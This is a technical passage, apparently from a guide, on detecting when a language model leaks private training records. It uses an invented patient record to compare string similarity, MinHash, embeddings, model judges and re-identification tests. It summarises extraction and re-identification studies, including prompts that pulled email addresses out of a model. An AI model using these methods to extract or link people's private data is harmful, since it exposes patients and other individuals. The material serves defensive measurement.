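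*BLEU*, a score designed for machine translation, combines four lengths of n-gram. Let pₙ be the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the record, counting a repeated n-gram no more often than the record contains it. Then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP penalizes short outputs. It is 1 if the output is at least as long as the record and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the record and c is the length of the output. For B, the four shares are 12/15, 8/14, 5/13 and 4/12, and BLEU is 0.49.

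| Output | Word edit distance | LCS / length of R | Near-verbatim recall | Jaccard, five-word shingles | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| C | 93% | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 80% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 80% | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the measures detects D, which has the same edit distance from R as E does. The measures don't account for which words have changed. Compared with R, the sentence "Anna Novak, 47, asked on 3 March how to stop taking sertraline after her divorce" has an edit distance of 13%, a Jaccard similarity of 0.69 and a BLEU score of 0.85. It is closer to R than B is on all three measures, although B names Maria Keller and this sentence doesn't.

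### Near copies that pass an exact filter

A 2022 experiment showed how much an exact test can miss. Ippolito and colleagues built their Bloom filter for *MemFree decoding*, a method that prevents a model from outputting any 10-token run stored in the filter. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a stored run. If it would, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero, and the model has to choose another.

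The researchers tested this on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They gave the models the first 50 tokens of 30,000 passages from the Pile, many of which occurred repeatedly in it, and compared the next 50 tokens the models generated with the originals. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 continuations exactly without MemFree and four with it. Those four occurred fewer than 10 times in the Pile, so they weren't in the filter.

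By an exact count, MemFree is close to a complete success, but BLEU scores against the originals stayed at around 0.6 regardless of model size. MemFree reduced similarity a good deal, especially for passages with many copies. When it failed, the model had changed a token or two and then continued copying. It misspelled a word, altered the punctuation or spacing, or wrote "&" for "and". Most outputs needed fewer than five changes in 50 tokens to pass the filter. Many of the closest copies were lists of numbers, which is worrying for records that contain phone numbers or test results.

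If every tenth token of a 50-token passage is changed, the copy shares no run of 10 tokens with the original, yet the edit distance is only 5 in 50 and the BLEU score is 0.76. A filter for eight-token runs would catch any 50-token copy within five edits of the original, because at least one run of that length must survive, but it would also block more ordinary phrases.

Ippolito and colleagues then counted near copies in outputs produced without MemFree. They called a continuation approximately memorized if its BLEU score was above 0.75. In the worst case, this gave twice as many memorized passages as the exact count. Earlier studies mostly counted exact copies, so they probably underestimated memorization by up to half on this kind of test.

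The doubling depends on the threshold, which the researchers chose by reading examples. Every example they read that scored above 0.75 was clearly memorized, as were some that scored lower. They warn that the threshold may overcount, because a human judge might not consider every flagged text a copy, and that it may also undercount. For short records, undercounting seems the bigger risk. Changing one word in the middle of R lowers BLEU to 0.80, and two well-separated changes lower it to 0.58. B, with three changes, scores far below the threshold, though most people would immediately call it a copy.

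### Searching large collections with MinHash

Scoring every pair of texts becomes impractical for large collections. A million documents form about 500 billion pairs, and Leskovec (2025) calculates in slides for the Stanford course *CS246* that comparing them at a million pairs a second would take five days. MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing find the pairs that are likely to be similar without comparing every pair.

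**MinHash** reduces each text to a short list of numbers, called a *signature*. It applies a hash function to every shingle in the text and keeps only the smallest result. Repeating this with, say, 100 different hash functions gives a signature of 100 numbers, however long the text is.

The probability that two signatures agree at any one position is the Jaccard similarity of the texts. When the shingles of both texts are pooled, each is equally likely to receive the smallest number. If the shingle that receives it is in both texts, both signatures keep that number and agree; otherwise they differ. The chance of agreement is therefore the number of shared shingles divided by the number in the pool. The signatures of R and B should agree at about 16 of 100 positions.

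The share of positions that agree estimates the Jaccard similarity J, with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/k) for k hash functions. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), on a corpus of Somali web pages, uses 64 hash functions, so the standard error is about 0.06 for texts with a similarity of 0.5.

**Locality-sensitive hashing** (LSH) avoids comparing all the signatures. The program cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and puts texts with an identical band into the same group. Two texts become a candidate pair if they share a group for at least one band. For texts with Jaccard similarity s, all r numbers in a band agree with probability sʳ. The band fails to match with probability 1 − sʳ, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, so

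P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

With b = 20 and r = 5, this works out as follows:

- At s = 0.8, one band matches with probability 0.328. All 20 fail with probability 0.0004, so the pair becomes a candidate with probability 0.9996.
- At s = 0.5, one band matches with probability 0.031, and the pair becomes a candidate with probability 0.470.
- At s = 0.2, one band matches with probability 0.0003, and the pair becomes a candidate with probability 0.006.

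With five-word shingles, R and B would become a candidate pair about twice in 1,000 tries. Seven-character shingles would raise that to 47%.

People who say they used MinHash "at 0.8" may have used quite different searches. *Wieszcz-XIX* and *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a corpus of German academic web pages, both aimed at a similarity of 0.8:

| Setting | s = 0.8 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
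| 20 bands of 5 (Leskovec) | 99.96% | 47% | 0.6% |
| 14 bands of 8 (*RefinedGAW*) | 92% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 8 bands of 8 (*Wieszcz-XIX*) | 77% | 3% | 0.002% |

*RefinedGAW* computed the exact similarity of 53,490 candidate pairs across six comparisons between corpora, and only 19 to 67% of the pairs reached 0.8, depending on the comparison. The number of candidates can therefore be several times the number of matches.

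Checking the candidate pairs removes false matches but can't recover pairs that LSH missed, as the Reflection Team acknowledges in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). To remove duplicates from its training samples, the team used seven-character shingles, MinHash and LSH, then accepted pairs with an exact Jaccard similarity of at least 0.95. The team also notes that paraphrases, translations and short questions inside long documents can score low.

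Most developers use these tools to remove duplicates from training corpora, and they suit that job because a few missed duplicates among billions of pages do little harm. But in a leak check, a missed pair may be a private record and its leaked copy. A clinic with a million short messages can instead search for short stretches of text that match exactly, then compute edit distances for the hits. This is slower but finds every copy within the stated number of edits.

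### Setting the threshold

A near-verbatim threshold is only useful if ordinary text rarely passes it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested theirs, which allows up to five token edits in a 50-token continuation, on Wikipedia passages. They prompted OLMo 2 32B with the openings of 10,000 passages from its training data and 5,000 from after its training cutoff. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced 0.61% of the training passages exactly and 1.62%, or 2.7 times as many, within five edits. For the later passages, the rate stayed near zero at every allowance from zero to five edits, so the looser rule produced hardly any false matches.

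Some of the extra copies might have been found without a looser rule. In a companion test on *The Great Gatsby*, typical differences included a space after a dash, which normalisation would remove. The researchers also measured the probability of near-verbatim output. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues count such a probability as evidence of memorization only if it exceeds a threshold computed on non-training text.

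The test supports allowing five edits in 50-token passages, but not in R, where five edits could replace a third of the words, or in D, where they could replace every word. The allowance should grow with the length of the text, so a percentage is a better starting point than a fixed count. A 10% limit would allow one changed word in R and five in a 50-word record.

Similarity scores also depend on length. With seven-character shingles, changing one digit of Maria Keller's age lowers the Jaccard similarity to 0.83, below the 0.95 threshold in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. A text must be at least about 280 characters long to reach 0.95 when one character in the middle is changed. A developer could therefore remove every near-duplicate above that threshold and still leave several versions of R in the training data, each with a different typing error.

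For short records, a percentage threshold also needs a minimum number of matching words. Otherwise a two-word record such as "thank you" would match every output that contains the phrase. For long texts, a limit on edits becomes too strict. Ahmed and colleagues consider small edit distances reasonable for passages of about 50 tokens, but not for outputs of thousands of tokens. If a model skips one chapter of a book and copies the rest perfectly, the missing chapter can use up all the allowed edits. Near-verbatim recall handles this case much better because it measures each block separately.

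The right minimum also depends on what the checker already knows. Ahmed and colleagues required 100 words because they were testing commercial models with undisclosed training data, so the match itself had to prove that the book was in that data. Their control was a novel published after the models' training cutoffs. All four models failed a preliminary test on it, so the control never reached the block filters and provides little evidence about whether 100 words is the right minimum. A clinic that fine-tuned a model on R knows that R was in the training data, and can reasonably investigate much shorter matches.

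The clinic still has to find out how similar its records are to one another. If its software writes every entry as "[name], [age], asked on [date] how to stop taking [medicine]", the records of two unrelated patients may be only a few edits apart. A threshold that works on Wikipedia would flag a correct entry about Anna Novak as a leak of Maria Keller's. The clinic can measure this similarity with matched controls, grouped by length, and tighten the threshold for each group until the controls rarely match. For heavily templated records, it may have to remove the template's fixed words before scoring.

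## Detecting paraphrase

Output C, "A newly divorced woman in her late forties wants to come off her antidepressant", scores at or near zero on every measure described so far, but it conveys most of R apart from the name, the date and the specific medicine. This is *paraphrastic leakage*, in which generated text conveys a record's particular content in different words. Detecting it requires comparing meanings. The usual method converts records and outputs into vectors, retrieves the records closest to each output, and compares those texts again in more detail. A person or a language model then judges the remaining pairs.

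### Embedding, retrieval and reranking

An *embedding model* converts a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two vectors u and v line up:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here d is the number of entries in each vector, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25 = 0.96. Many systems scale all vectors to length 1 in advance, so they only have to compute the numerator.

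For each output, the program returns the records with the highest cosine similarity. It should return many, because the paraphrased record is often not the closest match. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3 for reworded versions of test questions. For problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, the closest match was a reworded version 28.4% of the time, but the 100 closest matches included at least one reworded version for 75.9% of the problems.

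A single vector for a whole passage loses some of its detail, so a slower program reranks the shortlist. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, used ColBERTv2, which keeps a separate vector for every token. For each token of the output, it finds the most similar token in the candidate passage, then adds up these similarities. The researchers reranked 100 candidates per text. Most of the passages that ended up in first place had started in the top 20, so a longer shortlist would have changed little. Reranking did change the results, moving the second candidate into first place more than 700 times.

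### Chunk length and background similarity

Embedding models can process only a limited amount of text at once, so long documents must be split into chunks. Davydov and colleagues used chunks of 512 tokens that overlapped by 50. R would fill only about 5% of such a chunk, so the chunk's vector would mostly represent the surrounding text.

To measure the effect of chunk borders, the researchers took one sentence from the middle of each of 9,518 documents and moved the borders around it. The chunk containing the sentence usually ranked first, but it ranked one place lower on average when the sentence was at its end. This test was easy because the program searched for an exact sentence among the few chunks of one document. Finding a paraphrase of R among a million records is much harder. A clinic with short records should embed each one separately and, as with edit distance, compare it with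 record-length pieces of the output.

Similarity scores also vary with length and subject. Davydov and colleagues found such variation even in human-written text that was not in the training data. They therefore divided each model score by a human baseline:

calibrated score = raw similarity / median similarity of held-out human text of the same length and kind

They applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small open models. When the SmolLM models continued a human text, their scores were close to 1, about the same as the human baseline. Text generated without a prompt was closer to the training data.

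One of their examples shows why a high score is weak evidence of leakage. A SmolLM2 model, asked what happens if you swallow gum, answered that it is not harmful. That answer scored 4.88, nearly five times the human baseline. A longer answer from another version of the model, which warned of a blocked digestive system, scored 0.51. Short, commonplace sentences like E have close matches in any large collection. The researchers warn against using their scores to identify memorized content. They report medians over many texts, and a median can stay the same when one record leaks.

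### What string matching misses

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, compared embeddings with edit distance. They studied post-training data, the examples developers use to turn a pre-trained model into an assistant. They prompted OLMo 2 13B with only the markers that come before a user's message, then searched 939,000 post-training examples for the closest match to each output.

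One output was a multiple-choice arithmetic question that was also in the training data, with the same correct answer but four of the five options changed. Its similarity to the original was 0.699 by normalized edit distance and 0.986 by embedding. Barbero and colleagues counted a text as memorized above 0.9 on the first measure or 0.95 on the second, so only the embedding search caught it. String matching found almost no memorization in 100,000 outputs, while embeddings indicated a much higher rate in a million outputs. They estimate that string matching undercounts memorization by at least a factor of ten.

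That factor depends on the 0.95 threshold, which they chose by reading examples. They had no comparison set of non-members. Background similarity was also high. In a smaller test, outputs averaged a similarity of 0.857 to their closest training example even when the prompt was a single end-of-text marker.

The researchers also had a different idea of what makes two texts equivalent. They wanted to know whether a competitor could train a model on the extracted examples, and in their tests a model trained this way did about as well as the original on most benchmarks. Changing the incorrect answer choices in an arithmetic question makes little difference for training, but changing four numbers in a medical record could make the output describe a different patient.

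Spiesberger and colleagues tested standard string filters on the reworded questions they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Olmo's developers had already filtered the data in a similar way, which may have removed the easier cases.

### Names and numbers

Embeddings often give names too much weight. Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, wrote a story in which Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. In a second version, Jelani does the same in different words. In a third, Alejandro tracks the bird and eats it. In 13 of 14 embedding models, the first story was closer to the third, which has the same name, than to the second, which has the same plot. They then took film summaries and made 20 versions of each by changing only the names of people and countries. The average similarity between versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on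 the model.

This sensitivity probably helps with D, which contains Maria Keller's name, but it makes C harder to find, because C has no name to match. Manchanda and Shivaswamy suggest removing names before embedding. A clinic could search both with and without names and combine the results, but whoever judges the pairs needs the original texts, because without names a leak about Maria Keller looks the same as a sentence about Anna Novak.

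Numbers cause the opposite problem, because embedding models can place texts close together even when their figures differ. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The task also requires working out that 20% is more than 15%, so this result doesn't prove that embeddings lose numbers altogether. In the researchers' clinical example, a note recording a blood pressure of 120/80 has nearly the same wording as one recording 180/110, though only the second reading is dangerous.

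C replaces "47" with "late forties", which may be especially hard to match. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that in 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers depended more on shared digits and spelling than on their values. An embedding search is still useful for finding pairs to examine, but the checker has to compare ages, dates and doses separately.

### Setting a threshold from labelled pairs

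To choose a similarity threshold, the clinic needs pairs of outputs and records that people have labelled. The labellers decide whether each output conveys the record's particular content, only shares its topic, or is unrelated. They shouldn't see the similarity scores, which could influence them. For any threshold, the clinic can then calculate

precision = (flagged pairs that are true paraphrases) / (all flagged pairs)

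recall = (flagged pairs that are true paraphrases) / (all true paraphrases)

Suppose 40 of 500 labelled pairs are true paraphrases. If a threshold flags 50 pairs and 30 of them are true paraphrases, precision is 60% and recall is 75%. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Recall matters more at this stage, since a judge can still reject false matches but never sees the pairs the search discarded.

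The sample must include pairs with low scores, or the clinic can't estimate how many paraphrases it misses. It can label a larger share of the high-scoring pairs, as long as it weights the results. If it labels one in 10,000 pairs from the lowest band, each paraphrase found there stands for about 10,000. The clinic should then measure precision and recall again on new pairs, because a threshold tends to look better on the pairs used to choose it.

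Spiesberger and colleagues sampled pairs from the top 0.1% of similarity scores. Of the pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8, 60 to 85% were true duplicates, compared with almost none of those near the bottom of the sampled range. They didn't examine pairs outside the top 0.1%, so they describe their totals as lower bounds.

A threshold chosen for one embedding model may be useless for another. The cosine similarity of the two bird-feeding stories ranged from 0.58 to 0.86 across the 14 models. At a threshold of 0.8, the pair would have counted as a paraphrase under two models but not under the other twelve.

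### Judging C and E

An embedding search could easily return R for both C and E, because all three are about stopping an antidepressant. Cosine similarity is also symmetric, so it can't show whether an output covers most of a record or only one common part of it.

The wording of the judge's question therefore matters. It is better to ask whether the output conveys a combination of details that fits R and few other records than to ask, "Does R contain the information in this output?" For E, the answer to the second question is yes because R mentions stopping sertraline, but so does the record of every other patient who asked about it.

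E contains only one detail, a question about how to stop sertraline. If 400 patients asked about that, E fits all 400 records. C combines a recent divorce, a woman in her late forties and a wish to stop an antidepressant. If R is the only record that fits, C is a good candidate for paraphrastic leakage. If 30 records fit, C describes a group of patients, and nobody can say which record it came from, if any. The clinic can test this by showing the judge R and the records most similar to it, in random order, and asking which one the output describes. If the judge can't pick out R, it has found only a shared topic. Even a unique fit may be a coincidence, so the clinic also needs matched controls.

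The judge must also see the prompt, because C reveals nothing if the user's request already contained all the details in C. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* describes an earlier distinction between verbatim, paraphrase and idea memorization. In idea memorization, the output reveals information from the training text that was absent from the prompt, for example in condensed form.

If another company runs the judge model, the clinic would be sending that company private records to find out whether they had leaked. A model on the clinic's own computers avoids this but may make more mistakes.

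### Testing judges on code

Human opinion is the only standard for judging whether one passage of ordinary text paraphrases another. With computer code, researchers can run two programs and compare the results. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* to look for training code that models reproduced in a different form.

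They prompted four open models with the opening lines of functions from their training data. They chose functions containing logic that an owner might want to protect, usually 5,000 per dataset. An AI coding agent then ran the original function and the model's version on about ten different inputs. A function counted as functionally memorized if it met three conditions:

- The model's version behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs.
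- Its BLEU score against the original was below 0.75.
- A reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model from before training on that data, failed to reproduce the behaviour.

Between 0.3 and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. In one case, the original contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo 3 32B wrote a differently structured function that matched it on 80% of inputs, with a BLEU score of 0.26, while the reference model's version matched on none. Text similarity missed 92.2% of the functions whose behaviour OLMo 3 32B reproduced. Of the functions that text similarity flagged, 66.9% did not behave like the original.

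The third condition removes many false matches, because reference models reproduced up to 6.3% of the functions in some datasets. The control is imperfect because the later model had trained on much more than the functions under test, so some of the difference may come from better programming skills.

Running the code takes two to five minutes per function, so the researchers also tested faster methods on one dataset. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, the best model judge found 68% of the functional matches, text similarity measures found 26 to 29%, and embeddings did worse than the judges. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found anywhere from 37 to 68% of the matches, depending on how its instructions were worded.

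Even the best judge would produce many false alarms, because only 1.97% of the functions in that dataset were true matches. In 10,000 functions, it would find about 134 of the 197 matches and wrongly flag about 98 others, so roughly four in ten flags would be wrong.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

False alarms also distort the estimated leakage rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction that uses two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate is θ, the expected share of flagged outputs is

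p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose 1% of outputs leak a record, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 0.9% of all outputs correctly and 4.95% wrongly, or 5.85% in total. This raw rate is almost six times the true rate. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.01.

The clinic has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from pairs labelled by people, and small errors matter when leaks are rare. If it estimates the specificity at 96% instead of 95%, the corrected rate rises to 2.2%. At 94%, the corrected rate falls below zero. To estimate a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point, the clinic would need about 1,800 labelled pairs without leakage. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one dataset had only three labelled negatives, and three of its four corrected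 rates were negative. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is then small.

The formula corrects the total but not the individual verdicts. In the recommender study, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled out, so the overall rate was off by only four percentage points. This cancellation doesn't help a clinic that wants to know whether Maria Keller's record leaked. In the example with a 1% leakage rate, about 85% of flagged outputs would be false alarms, so a person should read every flagged pair. That person shouldn't see the judge's verdict first. The labelling form in the recommender study displayed it, and the researchers acknowledge that this pulls labellers towards agreement.

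### Paraphrase in another language

A model might also reveal R in German: "Maria Keller, 47, fragte am 3. März, wie sie nach ihrer Scheidung Sertralin absetzen kann." This translates all of R, but the longest run of words it shares with R is "Maria Keller 47", which is only as long as the longest run that the harmless E shares with R.

To compare outputs with records in another language, a checker can use a multilingual embedding model trained to give translations similar vectors, or first translate all outputs into the language of the records. Translation can introduce errors, particularly in medical terms. The clinic should include translated pairs in its labelled sample, since a threshold that works for English may not work across languages.

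Little published evidence shows how often models leak records across languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a memorization test on a multilingual model. The developers prompted the model with the first half of 965 training documents and measured how much its continuations overlapped with the originals in characters and words. Average overlap was low, but one Estonian medical text scored 47 out of 100. The training data contained five copies of this text in Estonian, as well as translated versions. The test can't show whether the translations contributed, and its overlap score would probably have missed a continuation in another language.

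### What models retain and what they can write

Some evidence suggests that models memorize wording much more than meaning. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) planted 100-token canaries in public-domain books and trained small open models on the books. Each canary appeared once in its original form and nine times in altered versions. The researchers measured how well membership inference could detect the original, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. From this they gave each altered copy a value ρ, which is 1 if the copy strengthens memorization as much as an exact copy and 0 if it has no effect.

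| Altered copies (GPT-Neo 1.3B) | ρ |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible words | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random words | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced with random words | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Preserving the meaning of the replaced words added only 0.11. Copies with 15 random words no longer made good sense, yet they had a larger effect than any of the paraphrases. The paraphrases that worked best also kept the most of the original wording. GPT-4o's paraphrases kept 29% of the four-token runs on average, and Llama's kept 8%. Shilov and colleagues conclude that memorization depends mostly on shared tokens, though they caution that larger models trained from scratch may behave differently. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built for studying memorization, provides similar evidence. After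 as few as four copies of a planted sentence, the models began to prefer its wording to a paraphrase.

These results measure how training text affects a model's memory of one exact wording, not how the model words its outputs. A model that has memorized R token by token can still produce C if a user asks for a summary or a filter blocks exact copies. The effect of paraphrases in the training data is also not negligible, since at ρ = 0.34 nine of them strengthen memorization about as much as three exact copies.

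The code study also suggests that repeated meaning matters for some kinds of leakage. Python functions that OLMo 3 32B reproduced only in behaviour had an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning in the training data, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with a model learning content from many differently worded versions. If Maria Keller's divorce and medication come up in a dozen differently worded messages, removing near-verbatim copies of R would leave the others.

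## Scoring the sensitive details that were revealed

Similarity is a poor measure of harm. A long copied licence is harmless, but the four words of example D, "Maria Keller sertraline withdrawal", reveal a patient's medicine. A single phone number can be just as damaging. To measure harm, a checker has to score what the text reveals about people.

### Finding identifiers and looking them up

An *identifier* is a detail that helps to pick out a person. Direct identifiers, such as a full name, phone number or email address, can often do this alone. Indirect identifiers, such as an age, a job or a home town, usually do it only in combination.

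Pattern rules catch sensitive details that have a fixed format, such as email addresses. *Named entity recognition* uses a model trained to label names, places and dates. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, combines the two. A developer can also ask a language model to list the personal details in a text.

The checker runs a detector on the outputs, converts each detail to a standard form (so that "3/3" and "3 March" agree) and looks it up in the records. Two ratios summarise the result:

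precision = (identifiers in the outputs that match the right record) / (all identifiers in the outputs)

recall = (identifiers in the records that the outputs reveal) / (all identifiers in the records)

A detector's own precision and recall measure how well it finds identifiers in text, regardless of whose they are. A detector can find every phone number in the outputs even if the model invented them all.

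A clinic that stores names and phone numbers in separate database fields can search the outputs for those values instead of using the detector to find them. This doesn't work for details that appear only in free text, such as Maria Keller's divorce.

### Linking an address to its owner

A model can output a real email address without being able to identify its owner. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, an archive of company emails that was in the GPT-Neo models' training data. They excluded Enron's own addresses because anyone could guess those from the pattern "firstname.lastname".

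The test for memorization was to prompt the models with the text that came before each address in the corpus. Given the 200 tokens before an address, the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, produced an address in 2,985 cases and the correct one in 285. Its precision was 9.5% and its recall 8.8%.

To test whether the model associated names with email addresses, the researchers gave it only the owner's name. The prompt "the email address of [name] is" produced one correct address. The best prompt, which imitated the header of a forwarded email, produced 40, or 1.24%. When the researchers removed the header's opening words and kept the rest, the model got none right. They concluded that it was mostly continuing familiar text and had learned little about who owned which address. For addresses that weren't in the training data, the header prompt was right 0.19% of the time.

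The model did much better with hints, getting 37% of email addresses right when the prompt included five other people's names and addresses at the same domain. But a simple rule that built addresses from names got 47%, so a correct address is weak evidence of leakage if it follows a pattern. Huang and colleagues judged the models relatively safe, but success generally rose with model size, and current models are far larger.

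*What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) describes a newer test of association that doesn't depend on one prompt. A tester would write several versions of "Maria Keller takes …" and compare the model's score for "sertraline" with its scores for 100 other medicines. The result is the share of versions in which the true answer ranks first. Random guessing would put it first about 1% of the time, but a common medicine like sertraline might rank first for almost any name, so the clinic should repeat the test with the names of people who have never taken the drug.

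The links between details and people also matter when scoring outputs. Suppose a model writes, "Maria Keller told Anna Novak, 47, on 3 March how to stop taking sertraline." A program that only compares lists of identifiers will find R's name, age, date and medicine, although the age and the medicine belong to another woman in this sentence. It's safer to compare statements about a person.

### Scoring claim by claim

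One way to do this is to break the record into *claims*, each stating a single fact. R has five claims: the patient is Maria Keller, she is 47, she asked on 3 March, she takes sertraline, and she is divorced. For each claim, a judge gives the output 1 point if it states the fact, half a point if it gives a vaguer or slightly wrong version, and 0 otherwise. The score is the total divided by the number of claims.

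| Output | Name | Age | Date | Drug | Divorce | Score | Drug linked to her name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| C | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0.40 | No |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | Yes |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | No |

C and D, which the similarity measures mostly missed, now score higher than E. But C and D tie, even though any stranger could identify the patient from D, and E gets 0.20 for naming a medicine that hundreds of other patients take. The last column fixes both problems, but it makes C look harmless, which it isn't if the reader is a colleague who knows about the divorce. The clinic should report the score and the link separately.

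The clinic could also weight the claims by sensitivity, since a medicine is more sensitive than the date of a question. Choosing the weights is hard, though. In *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting personal information, two sets of sensitivity ratings agreed 90.5% of the time, but agreement corrected for chance was only 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The same count works for several outputs together, including the search queries an agent sends, when each reveals a different claim.

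### What readers can infer after the identifiers are gone

If identifiers were all that mattered, removing them would make a record safe. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, tested this on patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They assumed an attacker who has the sanitised collection and already knows three facts about someone in it. The test had four steps:

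1. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each original record into claims.
2. The researchers picked three claims at random and reworded them to serve as the attacker's side knowledge.
3. A retrieval program searched the sanitised collection for each fact separately and chose the record that matched the most facts.
4. Llama compared that record with the original, claim by claim, on a scale from 1 (same information) to 3 (no support for the claim).

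The average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the *semantic distance*. A higher value means more privacy.

Microsoft's Azure tool for removing personal information reached a distance of 0.26 on both collections, so about 74% of the information was still available to the attacker. Without any sanitisation, the distance was 0.15. The same tool scored 0.99 out of 1 on MedQA by a measure that counts only surviving identifiers. That measure used Azure's own detector to find the identifiers, so any the detector missed didn't count against the tool.

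Other methods did better on MedQA. One had GPT-4o repeatedly guess a person's attributes and rewrite the text to hide them, which raised the distance to 0.53. Synthetic text from a fine-tuned GPT-2 reached 0.52, or 0.90 with DP at a very loose ε of 1,024. But the DP notes were close to useless, since a model answered 42% of the exam questions correctly with them and 44% with no patient notes.

The 74% is a share of the information, so it doesn't mean that the attacker identified 74% of the patients. The side knowledge alone supported 20% of the information in MedQA and 35% in WildChat, so not all of it came from the sanitised records. Every claim counts equally, so a normal lung examination adds as much to the score as a history of drug use. The Azure tool is designed to remove names and addresses, not symptoms, which are the reason anyone would want the notes.

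The claim scores seem sound. Three of the researchers rated 580 claims by hand, and Llama's scores had a correlation of over 0.9 with theirs. Xin and colleagues caution that similarity of meaning works better for medical conditions than for numerical details such as US Social Security numbers. They also treat the result as a lower bound on leakage, because a better attack might recover more.

If the clinic replaces "Maria Keller" with "[NAME]" in R, a colleague who knows that she is 47 and recently divorced could still find the record and learn about the sertraline.

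### Singling out one person

If k people fit the details equally well, the colleague has a 1/k chance of picking the right one. Suppose C came from a city where 60 women in their late forties have recently divorced. Someone who knows only those facts has a 1 in 60 chance of picking Maria Keller. In an office with one such woman, the chance is close to 1. The antidepressant doesn't help the colleague find her, because that is what the colleague is trying to learn.

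Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *RAT-Bench* to test 12 tools for anonymising text. For each person, they took five of nine indirect identifiers, such as date of birth, state and occupation, from US census survey data. They added one invented direct identifier, such as a phone number. GPT-4.1 then wrote a medical conversation, a chatbot exchange or a meeting transcript containing these details. After each tool had anonymised the text, another copy of GPT-4.1 tried to recover them.

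A person counted as re-identified if the attacker recovered the direct identifier. Otherwise, the researchers used the recovered details to estimate the chance of picking the right person out of the whole US population, and counted the person if that chance was above 0.2. A chance above 0.2 corresponds to a group of fewer than five people, a common limit for releasing data.

| How the text gave the details | Re-identified without anonymisation | Average after anonymisation |
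|---|---|---|
| In standard form | 100% | 44% |
| In unusual form, such as slang or odd formatting | 98% | 69% |
| Only by implication | 32% | 28% |

The tools hardly helped with implied details. These rates are probably higher than they would be for an average patient, because the researchers chose only people whose five indirect identifiers gave at least a 90% chance of picking them out. The test is still more informative than counting removed identifiers, because a tool that always deletes gender and home state can achieve high recall while leaving dates of birth, which narrow the search much more.

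The result also depends on the population and on what else is public. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) keeps the 0.2 limit but uses Malaysian population data for Malaysian records. *AgentDoxx* (2026), on agents that re-identify people through web searches, notes that a text that is anonymous when released can become identifiable as more outside information accumulates. A clinic that tests C today may therefore get a different result in five years.

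### How developers screen memorized text

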